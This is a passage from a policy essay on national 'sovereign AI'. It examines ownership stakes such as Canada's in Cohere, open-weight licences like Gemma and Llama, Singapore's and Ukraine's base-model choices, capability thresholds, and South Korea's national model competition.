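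Canada can't decide much with 4% of the votes, so its influence has to come from the contract. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere*, lists five commitments. These include requirements that Cohere keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 and commit C$1.7 billion to computing there. The government will pay in stages and check progress, which gives it some leverage until the last payment.

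The five commitments do not limit who may buy Cohere. A foreign company could acquire every share and keep the Toronto headquarters without breaking any of them, though Canada could still review the purchase under its investment law. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that venture capitalists were still asking what control the deal gives the government.

For Germany, the merger replaces a domestic developer with a friendly foreign one. Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it signed the agreement. These safeguards will protect Germany most if German authorities can enforce them against a Canadian parent. Germany has some protection either way, because Schwarz wants to run Cohere's models on its German cloud, STACKIT.

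### State companies and universities

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025, so the Saudi state can choose the company's managers and refuse to sell it. But owning Humain gives the state no power over MiniMax, the Chinese company that built Humain's Arabic model. Whether the model is Saudi or Chinese under the ownership criterion depends on whether its maker is Humain, which launched it, or MiniMax, which trained it. It is more sensible to treat MiniMax as the maker, since only MiniMax knows how to make the next model.

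State backing also doesn't remove the need for foreign partners. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the Emirati group behind K2-Think, but in 2023 the company said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to reassure its American partners. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Washington's influence came largely from the chips and technology that G42 wanted to buy, and would have been much the same if Microsoft had owned no shares.

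ETH Zurich and EPFL made Apertus with the supercomputing centre CSCS, which is part of ETH Zurich. Both universities are federal institutions without shareholders, so no company can buy them. This protects Apertus from a takeover better than any of the company structures does. The Swiss government sets the universities' strategic goals, appoints their presidents and pays for most of their work, but the law gives them considerable autonomy in research. Their funding is less secure, because Parliament can cut their budget and they can't sell shares to raise money. They may also lose staff to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all recruit in Zurich.

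### Are ownership tests too blunt?

The law firm CMS criticizes the EU's proposal to reserve some sensitive cloud work for European-owned providers, arguing that ownership and similar tests are "blunt" and arguably ineffective. In its best example, a Canadian court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce account data, despite arguments that the data was stored outside Canada and that the subsidiary had no access to it. A European company that serves American customers may similarly come under the CLOUD Act.

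CMS would treat ownership as relevant but not decisive, and would also look at who holds the encryption keys, who can log in and how easily a customer can leave. It notes that the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore all assess the security of cloud providers without excluding any because of their nationality.

The American comparison is weaker than it sounds. The United States has the world's largest cloud companies, so it hardly needs a rule to keep foreign ones out, and it does examine ownership for classified work. A contractor under foreign ownership, control or influence must first reduce that influence, for example by transferring the foreign owner's voting rights to American citizens with security clearances.

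The controls that CMS prefers are also better at protecting data than at keeping a service available, and none of them would have kept Fable running in June 2026. Customers face one less risk if no foreign government can give orders to their supplier's owners.

An ownership test is useful for detecting a foreign parent company, but it misses dependence on suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how France supports home-grown AI firms while still using foreign chips, and how India's developers rely on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It tells American policymakers that the United States can remain closely tied to its allies' AI through such "chokepoints", even as the allies seek more autonomy. Nvidia owns shares in both Mistral and Cohere and makes the chips that AI developers need. If it sold all its shares, both companies would need its chips just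 as much.

### What oil-producing states gained from legal title

Governments have taken ownership of strategic industries before without knowing how to run them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares sovereign AI contracts with the concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the oil-producing countries of the Middle East. These companies often took local names, but a historian quoted in the paper says the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil.

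In 1951 Iran nationalised the assets of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, but it lacked the skills and markets to run the industry alone. The British withdrew their technicians and organised a boycott, and Iran could neither run its huge refinery at Abadan properly nor sell much oil. After a coup in 1953, Iran kept legal title and received a larger share of the money than before nationalisation, but it had very little control. A consortium of Western companies ran the industry, sold the oil and split the profits equally with the state.

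Later nationalisations didn't end dependence on foreign expertise either. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* says this was partly because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Governments that couldn't scrutinise what the companies were doing had only "token authority" over them, even under the more favourable contracts of the 1970s.

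Saudi Arabia did better by buying Aramco from its American owners gradually, between 1973 and 1980, and keeping their help while Saudis learned the business. Aramco now scores its suppliers on how much they train Saudis, do research in the country and pay in Saudi salaries. The paper suggests measuring AI deals similarly, distinguishing skills that work anywhere from skills tied to one vendor's products. Nvidia's NeMo, a set of tools for building models, is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, a developer with 4,000 GPUs would owe $18 million a year.

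The comparison has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Foreign oil companies came for something in the ground, while AI companies offer to bring the resource with them, and a country can in principle develop AI anywhere. The oil in a seized field will probably still be valuable in 20 years, but a state that seizes an AI developer gets weights that will soon be out of date and engineers who can resign. Skills therefore matter even more for AI than they did for oil. Foreign markets matter less, because a government can use a model in its own ministries even if nobody abroad wants to buy it. A model can also be copied, so it can stay in the country after its maker has been sold.

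### A foreign buyer after the weights are public

Suppose a Danish developer publishes its model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and an American company buys all of the developer's shares a year later. The licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, so Danish hospitals with their own copies can keep running and changing the model. If the United States banned all further cooperation right after the sale, the hospitals would be no worse off than before it.

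Denmark has lost control of the developer's next model. The new American parent company can keep future weights private, drop support for Danish, or move the team to Seattle. It also gets everything the developer didn't publish, which might include the training data, the code and notes on failed experiments. The more immediate problem is for hospitals that use the developer's online service instead of running their own copy of the model, because an American court could now obtain their patients' questions through the parent company.

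If the developer had never published the weights, Denmark would have lost the current model too, except for whatever its contracts protected. Because the weights are public, engineers who dislike the new owner can also resign, subject to their contracts, and build on them with Danish money.

### Preventing a sale, or preparing for one

States can screen foreign investment. Since 2022, British law has required buyers to get government approval before they acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Google didn't need this approval when it bought DeepMind. But screening works best when the buyer acquires shares, and an AI developer's most valuable asset may be its team. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American developer Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided that it could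 review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. A security law that covers only share purchases might not apply to a similar deal.

A golden share gives a government special rights, such as a veto over a sale, without a large investment. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government got a golden share that lets the president block a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh or a transfer of production abroad. Canada could have asked for a veto over Cohere's sale in return for C$1.6 billion, and the veto might have given it more control than 4% of the votes. EU governments have less freedom to do this. The Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares for deterring investors from other member states, though it accepts narrow powers that public security requires.

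A government can also prepare for a sale by having the developer deposit the weights with a neutral third party, which releases them if a specified event occurs, such as a bankruptcy, a refusal of service or a sale to a foreign buyer. Software customers have long used this arrangement, called escrow, for source code. The deposit should also include the tokenizer and the code that runs the model, and preferably the training data and recipe. The developer has to add each new version, and someone should periodically load the deposited files on another machine to check that they work. The contract also needs to give the government a licence that survives the sale, because otherwise it could receive the weights without the right to use them.

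## Possession of the weights

Escrow gives a government a model's files only after something has gone wrong. Many national projects have the files from the start, because they download weights that a foreign company has published. These projects meet the weights criterion, by far the cheapest of the five, if the licence lets them run and change the model.

### What the files allow

A usable copy consists of the weights, the tokenizer and a short file describing the model's design. With these and some free software, a holder can run the model on a machine with no outside connection. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* describes a model with 32 billion weights that runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight the model would need 64 gigabytes, so the laptop must be running a compressed copy, and compression usually reduces accuracy a little.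 Larger models need much more memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B takes up nearly 800 gigabytes, and just holding it in memory uncompressed takes at least five of Nvidia's B200 chips.

The holder of the weights can also change them and keep the modified version. Some suppliers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model over the internet, but the supplier keeps the new weights and can withdraw them.

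Some checks are only possible with the weights. Engineers who have them can measure what happens inside the model while it answers, compare its weights with another model's, as Naver's critics did, and run millions of test questions on it without the supplier watching. The copy also stays the same, so a hospital that tests a model in March knows it is running the same one in October. It can't know this about a service that the supplier updates.

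The weights don't show which texts the model learned from. According to the OSAI Index (2025), a European register of how open AI models are, Meta has published no datasheet (a systematic description of the training data) for Llama 4. The holder of such a model can't rebuild it or check whether its maker had permission to use the text. The files also don't come with newer versions, chips to run them on, or help when someone discovers a flaw.

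### Licences, and what happens after a breach

Countries get weights on four kinds of terms:

- Fully open: the maker also publishes the training code and the data, or the means of rebuilding it, as the Swiss team did with Apertus.
- Permissive licence: anyone may use, change and sell the model, but the data may stay secret. Google's Gemma 4 is an example.
- Restricted licence: anyone who accepts certain conditions may use the weights, as with Llama.
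- Private delivery: a supplier hands over unpublished weights under a contract. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM may be a case, since CNAS reports that the Chinese company 01.AI helped to build it, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base.

The licences differ most in what they require of a holder who breaks them. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that this generation is released under Apache 2.0, the licence SK Telecom chose for A.X K1. Earlier Gemma models remain under Google's much stricter *Gemma Terms of Use*, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has further conditions.

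| | Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Earlier Gemma models | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None in the licence | Google's list, and anything illegal | Meta's list, and anything illegal, including breaches of trade law |
| Conditions for passing the model on | Include the licence and mark changed files | Bind every recipient to Google's restrictions | Display "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama" |
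| Who needs special permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
| After a breach | The holder may face a copyright claim | Google may end the licence, and the holder must then delete all copies and derivatives | Meta may end the licence, and the holder must then delete its copies of Llama |
| Courts | Not specified | Santa Clara County, California | California |

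Neither company can end its licence at will. But both licences require users to obey applicable law, so if the United States imposed sanctions on a country, a ministry there might be in breach without having done anything new.

Google's older terms also count any model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma as a derivative, which is a wider definition than most engineers would use. A country could start from random weights, satisfy South Korea's rule about initialising them, and still have to delete its model after a breach of those terms because it had used Gemma to write the training text.

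Meta lets licensees own the changes they make to Llama, but those changes only work when applied to Meta's weights. A country that had to delete Llama would own its changes without being able to use them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, although these companies may use other people's products that contain the models. The main Llama 4 models all handle images, so a Greek company that had built on an earlier Llama could not simply switch to Llama 4.

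Enforcing these licence terms against a state would be difficult. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could cut off a customer of its own cloud, but it couldn't disable a file on an unconnected machine in Taipei. A Californian judgment would have little force against a foreign government. But many national models come from private developers, and a private developer with American customers would probably comply. Lawyers also disagree about whether weights, which no human wrote, can be copyrighted. If they can't, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it.

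For a government that wants to be safe from both technical and legal recall, a permissive licence is the best of these options, and Google's change of terms for Gemma 4 was a gain. Private delivery is the hardest to judge because the contract is usually secret and outsiders can't test the model. They also can't publish improvements to it, and export controls can restrict unpublished weights much more easily than weights anyone can download.

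### One day, one year, three years

One argument is that possessing the weights is enough for sovereignty, because a country that can run and change a model forever depends on nobody for it. Lee Kyung-jeon held a similar view and thought South Korea should care about rights instead of origins.

To apply the withdrawal test, suppose Portugal's health service runs a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 4 on its own machines. One day after a complete cut-off, nothing has changed for doctors and patients. The engineers have lost access to foreign websites, so they need to have stored the software and its documentation along with the weights.

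After a year the model still works, though a few of the chips have probably failed. It contains no information about new medicines, but staff can include the relevant documents with each question or fine-tune the model on them. If the software that runs the model is open source, Portuguese engineers with enough skill can repair its security flaws themselves.

After three years the weights are as good as they were, but the machines have deteriorated. Spare parts have run out or become expensive, and the health service may have to ration use of the model. Foreign hospitals are also likely to have much better models. Portugal can't get a newer version of Gemma and can't rebuild the old one, since Google hasn't published the training data.

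If the health service had chosen Apertus instead, it would also have the training recipe. To train a successor, it would still need a stored copy of the training text and thousands of working GPUs, and it is hard to imagine finding those GPUs during a complete cut-off. For the first three years, then, full openness would be less useful than a stock of spare chips. It would be more useful in a partial cut-off, where Portugal loses its model supplier but can still buy hardware.

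The argument is right about the weights file but too optimistic about the service that runs the model. It also doesn't cover where the next model will come from.

### Where the base models come from

The usual reply is that a country doesn't need any particular supplier as long as several compete. If Meta stops publishing model weights, Taiwan can build on Gemma, Mistral or Qwen instead.

In the first version of CNAS's index, 23 projects that built on someone else's model disclosed 36 uses of a base model, as some projects used more than one. According to Consensus Drift, Llama accounted for 14 of these uses, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. Three more were uses of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. American companies therefore supplied the base model in nearly two-thirds of the disclosed uses.

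By mid-2026, American models made up about three-fifths of the foreign bases. Llama was still first, and Gemma had drawn level with Mistral, according to CNAS. Chinese models, rarely used before 2025, now appeared in six countries: Kazakhstan and five that used Qwen, which were Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, the home of K2-Think.

These figures count projects, so a small pilot counts as much as a model that a whole civil service uses. They also give little information about when a project changed supplier. For example, the index's only Qwen project from before 2025 is SEA-LION, which began in 2023, but Alibaba and Singapore announced its Qwen version in 2025.

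### Singapore changes base

SEA-LION is the best evidence that changing suppliers works. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first version from scratch, partly because Meta hadn't disclosed where Llama 2's data came from. Computer Weekly reported that the team avoided copyrighted text and that Southeast Asian material made up 13% of the training data, compared with 0.5% for Llama 2.

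The team then moved to foreign base models and has used several since. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes two models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Gemma 2. The first is called Llama-SEA-LION because Meta's licence requires its brand to come first. A version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed in November 2025. AI Singapore also built a model of the same generation on Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, so TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstates the move by presenting it as a change of sides. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* describes a more recent model built on Qwen3.6, and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports a variant based on Apertus.

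Each change of base model means fine-tuning again, but Singapore can reuse its regional data, its tests and its engineers' experience. The tests are particularly useful because the team can use them to compare base models before choosing one.

Competition also seems to have given Singapore some bargaining power. Google provided training machines and scientific advice for the Gemma version, and Alibaba provided technical support for the Qwen version. Alibaba says the Qwen version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, which is less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had already used to train the base model.

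Singapore first trained a model from scratch so that it would know what was in the data. It gave up that advantage by building on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers all keep their training data private, so switching among the three does not help. Only the variant built on Apertus restores that advantage.

In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister Tan (2025) described SEA-LION as a model that understands the region but doesn't compete with frontier models. It is part of a S$70 million programme also meant to develop research skills and talent, so Singapore is paying partly to keep the ability to adapt future models.

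### Ukraine chooses Gemma

Ukraine planned from the start to build its national model, Siaivo ("radiance"), on an existing one. Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator, is funding and leading the work and will hand the finished model to the state, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. Total Telecom's *Kyivstar Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM* reports that the partners chose Google's Gemma as the base after what they called an extensive evaluation, and that Google's cloud provides the computing for large-scale training.

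Ukraine's exposure to Google therefore depends on the stage of the project. If Google withdrew during training, the project would lose the machines it trains on and might have to start again elsewhere. Once the state has the weights, Google can't stop it from running them.

Ukraine's digital ministry has repeatedly delayed the release of its national language model, Сяйво. It first promised a version by December 2025, then by the end of spring 2026, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ*. In June the team was still finishing a trial model with 4 billion weights to practise training and testing before paying for the larger one. By August the ministry was aiming for a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM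 "Сяйво" у січні 2027*. Collecting good Ukrainian text from about 90 institutions takes much longer than downloading Gemma, which takes hours at most, especially since some of the text exists only on paper.

Ukrainian reports differ on which Gemma the team is using. Економічна правда names Gemma 4, but InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) names Gemma 3. The difference matters because the government wants to publish Siaivo's base version and the Ukrainian datasets. It can publish the model for almost any use if the base is Gemma 4, but if the base is Gemma 3, everyone who receives Siaivo has to accept Google's restrictions, and Google could require a user who broke them to delete the model. Ukraine can publish the datasets either way, subject to the rights of whoever wrote the texts, and they would still be useful with a different base.

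### If all the suppliers stop

Competition protects a country only while suppliers keep publishing their models, and they could all stop without coordinating. Publishing a model gives away something expensive to make, and the safety case for keeping models closed gets stronger as they become more capable. Meta's reviewers found that Muse Spark, before safeguards, crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities, according to Consensus Drift. Any supplier whose model reaches that level has to decide whether publishing it is safe, so several might stop at about the same time for the same reason. Governments could also intervene, and a US government order might stop Meta and Google on the same day.

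Access to model weights became easier in some cases and harder in others in 2026. Google loosened its licence with Gemma 4. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, then returned to open releases in August. Alibaba, whose Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 had given Singapore and others good bases to work on, signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Nobody planning a national model in January could have predicted all of this, which is a reason not to plan around a single model family.

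A complete halt to open-weight releases is still unlikely in the near future. The suppliers answer to different governments, and Mistral has new funding and has made open weights central to its business. National projects also add to the supply, with Japan, India, Germany and South Korea training ambitious models from scratch. If everyone did stop, countries could still use the models already published, but they would have no newer ones to replace them.

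Chatham House similarly judges that, for middle powers, relying on foreign open models is "significantly better" than relying on foreign proprietary ones, though it warns that some dependence may remain. The June 2026 cut-off supports this ranking, because no comparable order could have removed a downloaded copy of Llama. The ranking covers only dependence, so a hospital might still choose a closed model that makes far fewer mistakes.

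### How far can adaptation go?

The harm from being stuck with an old base model depends on how much its holders can improve it. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency and large legal databases, has tested this with Imperial College London. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how a team of at most three dozen people further trained Qwen3.5-397B for law, tax and journalism, taking care to preserve its other abilities. The team took three months from its first experiments with that base and never used more than 368 GPUs. The final training run cost under $450,000.

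The average score over 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. Some results changed much more than others:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
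| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Political neutrality and long documents account for just over half of the total gain. Without the neutrality test, the improvement shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.7. A government would care most about that test, because the result suggests that a determined team can remove much of a foreign model's political slant. Compression might bring the slant back, though, as it did with Perplexity's model. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area that got mildly worse, but their table also shows lower scores for factual accuracy and robustness.

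They conclude that, for nearly everyone, skill in adapting models is a better route to sovereignty than pre-training. They cite what they call a consensus that more large-scale pre-training no longer brings big improvements, and argue that a team can build later generations from its own previous model. They expect that after a few rounds it will hardly matter that the first model came from Alibaba.

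The results support part of this. A country with good engineers and good data can do far more with a downloaded model than teach it some local vocabulary. But Qwen scored 73.0 before Thomson Reuters adapted it, and skill at adaptation would not have produced that starting point. The claim about later generations is a forecast, because this was the first generation. A team working from its own old models might also gain less each time, while anyone who could still pre-train moved ahead.

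The low cost of the final run is also a little misleading. Chen and colleagues put the total cost at about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments, with much of it going to reusable tools. That is more than five times Taiwan's budget for TAIDE, though still affordable for most governments. Thomson Reuters also owns data that few health or education ministries could match. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred its system to five from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the preference was clear on legal questions. However, its system could search the company's legal databases, while the others had access to the open web.

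### Can a country own a model that everyone can download?

Most governments publish the weights of their own models. Consensus Drift counts 43 of the 50 model projects in the first index, or 86%, as open or promised as open. Of those 43, 37 had released their weights, 26 under permissive licences and 11 with restrictions, and the other six had only promised to. Three projects, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were closed, and the status of the remaining four was unclear.

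More than one country can be sovereign over running and changing a model whose weights are public, whereas two governments can't both have final authority over the same town. If Kenya downloads Apertus, Switzerland's copy works as before, and each country can retrain its own copy without asking the other. Apertus is Swiss in the sense that Swiss institutions made it and know how to make the next one.

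Many people in the industry also see no conflict between sovereignty and open source. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 233 people for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. About 94% thought global collaboration essential to sovereign AI, and 90% thought open source essential or very important. The foundation has an obvious interest in that answer, and its respondents may well share it, so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners believe than of whether sovereignty and open source are compatible.

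A government that keeps its weights private can charge for access, deny the model to an enemy, or withdraw it after discovering that criminals are using it. Privacy also makes the model harder to attack. If the weights are public, attackers can search on their own machines for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try those prompts on a ministry that uses the same weights.

Those advantages matter for a military or police model and much less for one that helps children with homework. A government can also publish a general model, let universities and foreigners find its faults, and keep private the version it has fine-tuned on tax files or intelligence reports. The Apache 2.0 licence allows this even if the general model came from abroad, since it doesn't require anyone to publish what they build.

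## Capability: must a sovereign model be competitive?

Under the capability criterion, a model is sovereign only if it can replace the foreign models people would otherwise use. A country could train a model from scratch, run it at home, own its developer and keep the weights, and the model would still fail this criterion if nobody wanted to use it. Capability is the only one of the five criteria that concerns how good a model is rather than who controls it, and people disagree about whether it belongs in a definition of sovereignty.

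Those who want a capability condition can set the bar at four quite different heights:

| Threshold | What the model must do | When the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Match the best models in the world | Whenever anyone releases a better one |
| Fixed share | Reach, say, 95% of the best models' performance | Whenever anyone releases a better one |
| Named tasks | Do particular jobs, such as translating tax letters, to a set standard | When the job itself gets harder |
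| Fallback | Keep essential services going if foreign models become unavailable | When those services come to need more from AI |

Parity and a fixed share both depend on what foreign companies do next, so a model can lose its status without changing. The standard for a named task usually doesn't change, since a tax letter is no harder to translate after OpenAI releases a new model. Cyber defence is an exception because attackers may get the new models too. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fears about access to foreign models have sped up the government's push to control the systems that defend critical infrastructure. A fallback model for cyber defence would have to be close to the frontier, whereas a much weaker one would be good enough for drafting letters.

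### The case for a capability condition

The argument for including performance runs as follows:

1. People and organisations mostly choose the model that does their work best.
2. If the domestic model is much worse, they will go on using foreign services, whatever the government has spent.
3. Foreign suppliers and their governments can then still cut off the services that the country really uses.
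4. The country can't bargain with them either, because they know that it has nowhere else to go.

A government can get round the second step by ordering its own staff to use the domestic model. But it can't easily order private companies to do the same, and officials with a poor tool at work may paste work documents into ChatGPT at home.

The bargaining step is the strongest, and it holds even if the country never switches. Suppose a foreign service is worth €10 million a year to the Austrian tax office. A domestic model would be worth €6 million and cost €1 million to run, so the office could gain €5 million a year by using that instead. The foreign supplier can therefore charge up to €5 million before the office would do better to leave. If the domestic model were so bad that its work was worth only €1 million, the supplier could charge up to €10 million. (Both figures ignore the cost of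 switching, which would let the supplier charge more.)

The decent model saves Austria up to €5 million a year even when nobody uses it, so requiring people to choose the domestic model is too strict. They have to be able to use it, with machines and trained staff ready, and the supplier has to believe that they would.

### Weak states are sovereign too

On one view, requiring a sovereign model to be competitive confuses independence with power. Sovereignty concerns who makes the decisions, and a state can make its own decisions and carry them out badly. Luxembourg has a smaller army than France, for example, but is not generally considered less sovereign because of it.

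Requiring a sovereign model to match the best models available would also have strange results. Switzerland could never have called Apertus sovereign, and a country that did reach the frontier would lose its sovereignty the next time an American company released a better model, even though nothing had changed at home. Only the United States, and perhaps China, could expect to meet the requirement for long.

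Sovereignty over a model requires the means to act as well as the right, which a supporter of a competitiveness condition could cite in its favor. But the means a country needs depend on what it decides to do. To run, change or stop a model, it needs chips, engineers and the weights, but the model doesn't need a high score on a physics test. To keep translating asylum files after a foreign supplier leaves, it also needs a model that can translate.

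The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different things. A country can fully control a bad model, but that model can't make it independent at any particular task. Governments tend to justify national models by promising practical benefits such as safer hospitals and better public services, so they can't dismiss poor performance because the model is fully theirs.

Suppose a public university in Ljubljana owns a model that Slovenes trained from scratch and run on their own machines, but it gets most questions wrong. Slovenian hospitals instead use an excellent American model over the internet. If the United States banned all further cooperation, the hospitals would lose the American model, and the Slovenian one would still run but be too inaccurate to help anyone. The Slovenian model does too well on the withdrawal test if merely running it counts as something "the country could still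 do". It is fairer to apply the test to a specific task, such as hospital work, for which Slovenia could use neither model after the ban.

Before the cut-off, though, the hospitals are far better off with the American model. The Slovenian model might still be worth its cost if building it prepares engineers to build a better successor, but then the government should judge it by what those engineers learned.

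### Is access worth more than ownership?

In the foreword to a paper from his institute, by Song and colleagues, Tony Blair calls failing to get and use the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today". The institute thinks many governments worry about the wrong danger. On this view, countries without the best systems will depend on countries that have them, and will be worse at defending themselves, growing their economies and running public services. The paper's first recommendation is secure access to frontier models. Song and colleagues expect most of the value to come from using models, and consider training a frontier model far beyond most countries' means.

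A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a foreign model does work worth 100 a year, a domestic one does work worth 60, and each year there is a one in ten chance of losing the foreign model for six months. The foreign model is still worth 95 a year on average, so a government that could have only one should choose the foreign model, unless cut-offs were much more common or much longer. Keeping the domestic model as a spare would raise the average only to 98, before subtracting its cost.

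But the average understates the harm a government fears most, which is losing access during a crisis. A hospital that loses its admissions system in an epidemic suffers far more than a twentieth of a year's inconvenience. Cut-offs also aren't random, because a foreign government can time one to do the most harm, or get what it wants by threatening one. The June 2026 order cut off access to Anthropic's newest models five months after the institute published its paper, even though there was no quarrel with the countries that lost access.

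Song and colleagues accept part of this reply. They want countries to have "credible fallback options" for critical services such as national security and health care, and some domestic computing to run them on. They object to replicating frontier models at home, which they call neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. They also recommend small models adapted to local needs. The paper is therefore more moderate than its foreword, and its position amounts to buying the best models while keeping adequate ones in reserve.

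The advice on access still assumes that somebody will sell it reliably. CNAS, which wants other countries to build on American technology, urges Washington to make access "more predictable, transparent, and reliable", which suggests that it currently falls short. The Tony Blair Institute also has a commercial connection, since one of its largest donors is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company, Oracle, sells cloud services to governments.

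### What 95% of the frontier means

South Korea launched a national competition in June 2025 with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. How demanding that target is depends on the scale used to measure performance.

Suppose the best model scores 90 out of 100 on a test. A model with 95% of that score gets 85.5. The leader gets 10 questions in every 100 wrong and the national model 14.5, which is 45% more errors. If s is the leader's score as a fraction of the maximum, a model that just meets the target makes

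(1 − 0.95s) / (1 − s)

times as many errors as the leader. This comes to 1.05 when the leader scores 50%, 1.45 at 90% and 5.95 at 99%. The target therefore gets more lenient as the leaders approach a perfect score.

The difference grows again when a model has to complete many steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other. If the leading model gets 99% of steps right, it finishes the task 82% of the time. A model with 95% of that accuracy gets 94.05% of steps right and finishes only 29% of the time. A ministry could truthfully report that its model had reached 95% of the leader's performance even though it failed more than two-thirds of these tasks.

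On some scales, one model's score as a percentage of another's has no meaning. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between two models is meaningful. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores about 142.7, which is 95% of the score of GPT-5, released eight months later. If Epoch had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50, all the distances would be the same, but o1 would have 85% of GPT-5's score.

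A usable version of the target would name the tests and the leading models, and set a limit on errors or on how many months a model may trail the leader. It would also have to allow for the leader's progress. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the National Assembly, made a similar point when the government explained in September 2026 that the AI landscape had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

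### South Korea drops its highest scorer

The ministry's second evaluation, in August 2026, gave the target little weight. It covered K-EXAONE 2.0 from LG AI Research, A.X K2 from SK Telecom, Solar Open2 from Upstage, and Motif 3 from Motif Technologies, a startup that joined after Naver was eliminated. As in January, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts and 25 to users. The four teams averaged 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from experts and 17.6 from users, according to Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

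The ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests on subjects from coding and physics to the use of banking tools. NIA, a Korean state agency, set the tests for the other 15 points. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on the index, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry said that all four scored above 31, so LG's figure is presumably rounded. LG had come first on benchmarks in January, with 33.6 points out of 40, which suggests that a ranking can depend heavily on the choice of tests.

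Motif's score of 47 ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, but the ministry eliminated it. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif's technology but said it had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The ministry praised LG for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom for its strength in mathematics and Korean and its large commercial deployments, and Upstage for its links to the web portal Daum and the Korean chip company FuriosaAI.

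Lee's and 서's figures are enough to test the three survivors against the 95% target, although neither source gives the world's top score at that date. That score must have been at least 47, because Motif scored 47. Upstage therefore reached at most 79% of the top score, SK Telecom 75% and LG 66%, all below the target. Motif would have met it only if the top score had been no more than 49.5.

The points system made Motif's lead look small. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became 4 points out of 100 in the competition. The gap between the best and worst teams in the user evaluation was 5 points. In a briefing transcribed by 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, Ryu said that no single category decided the result. A panel of 185 members of the public accounted for 10 of the user points and didn't change the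 outcome. In response to complaints about tuning models to do well on known tests, Ryu said Artificial Analysis had told the ministry that it found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

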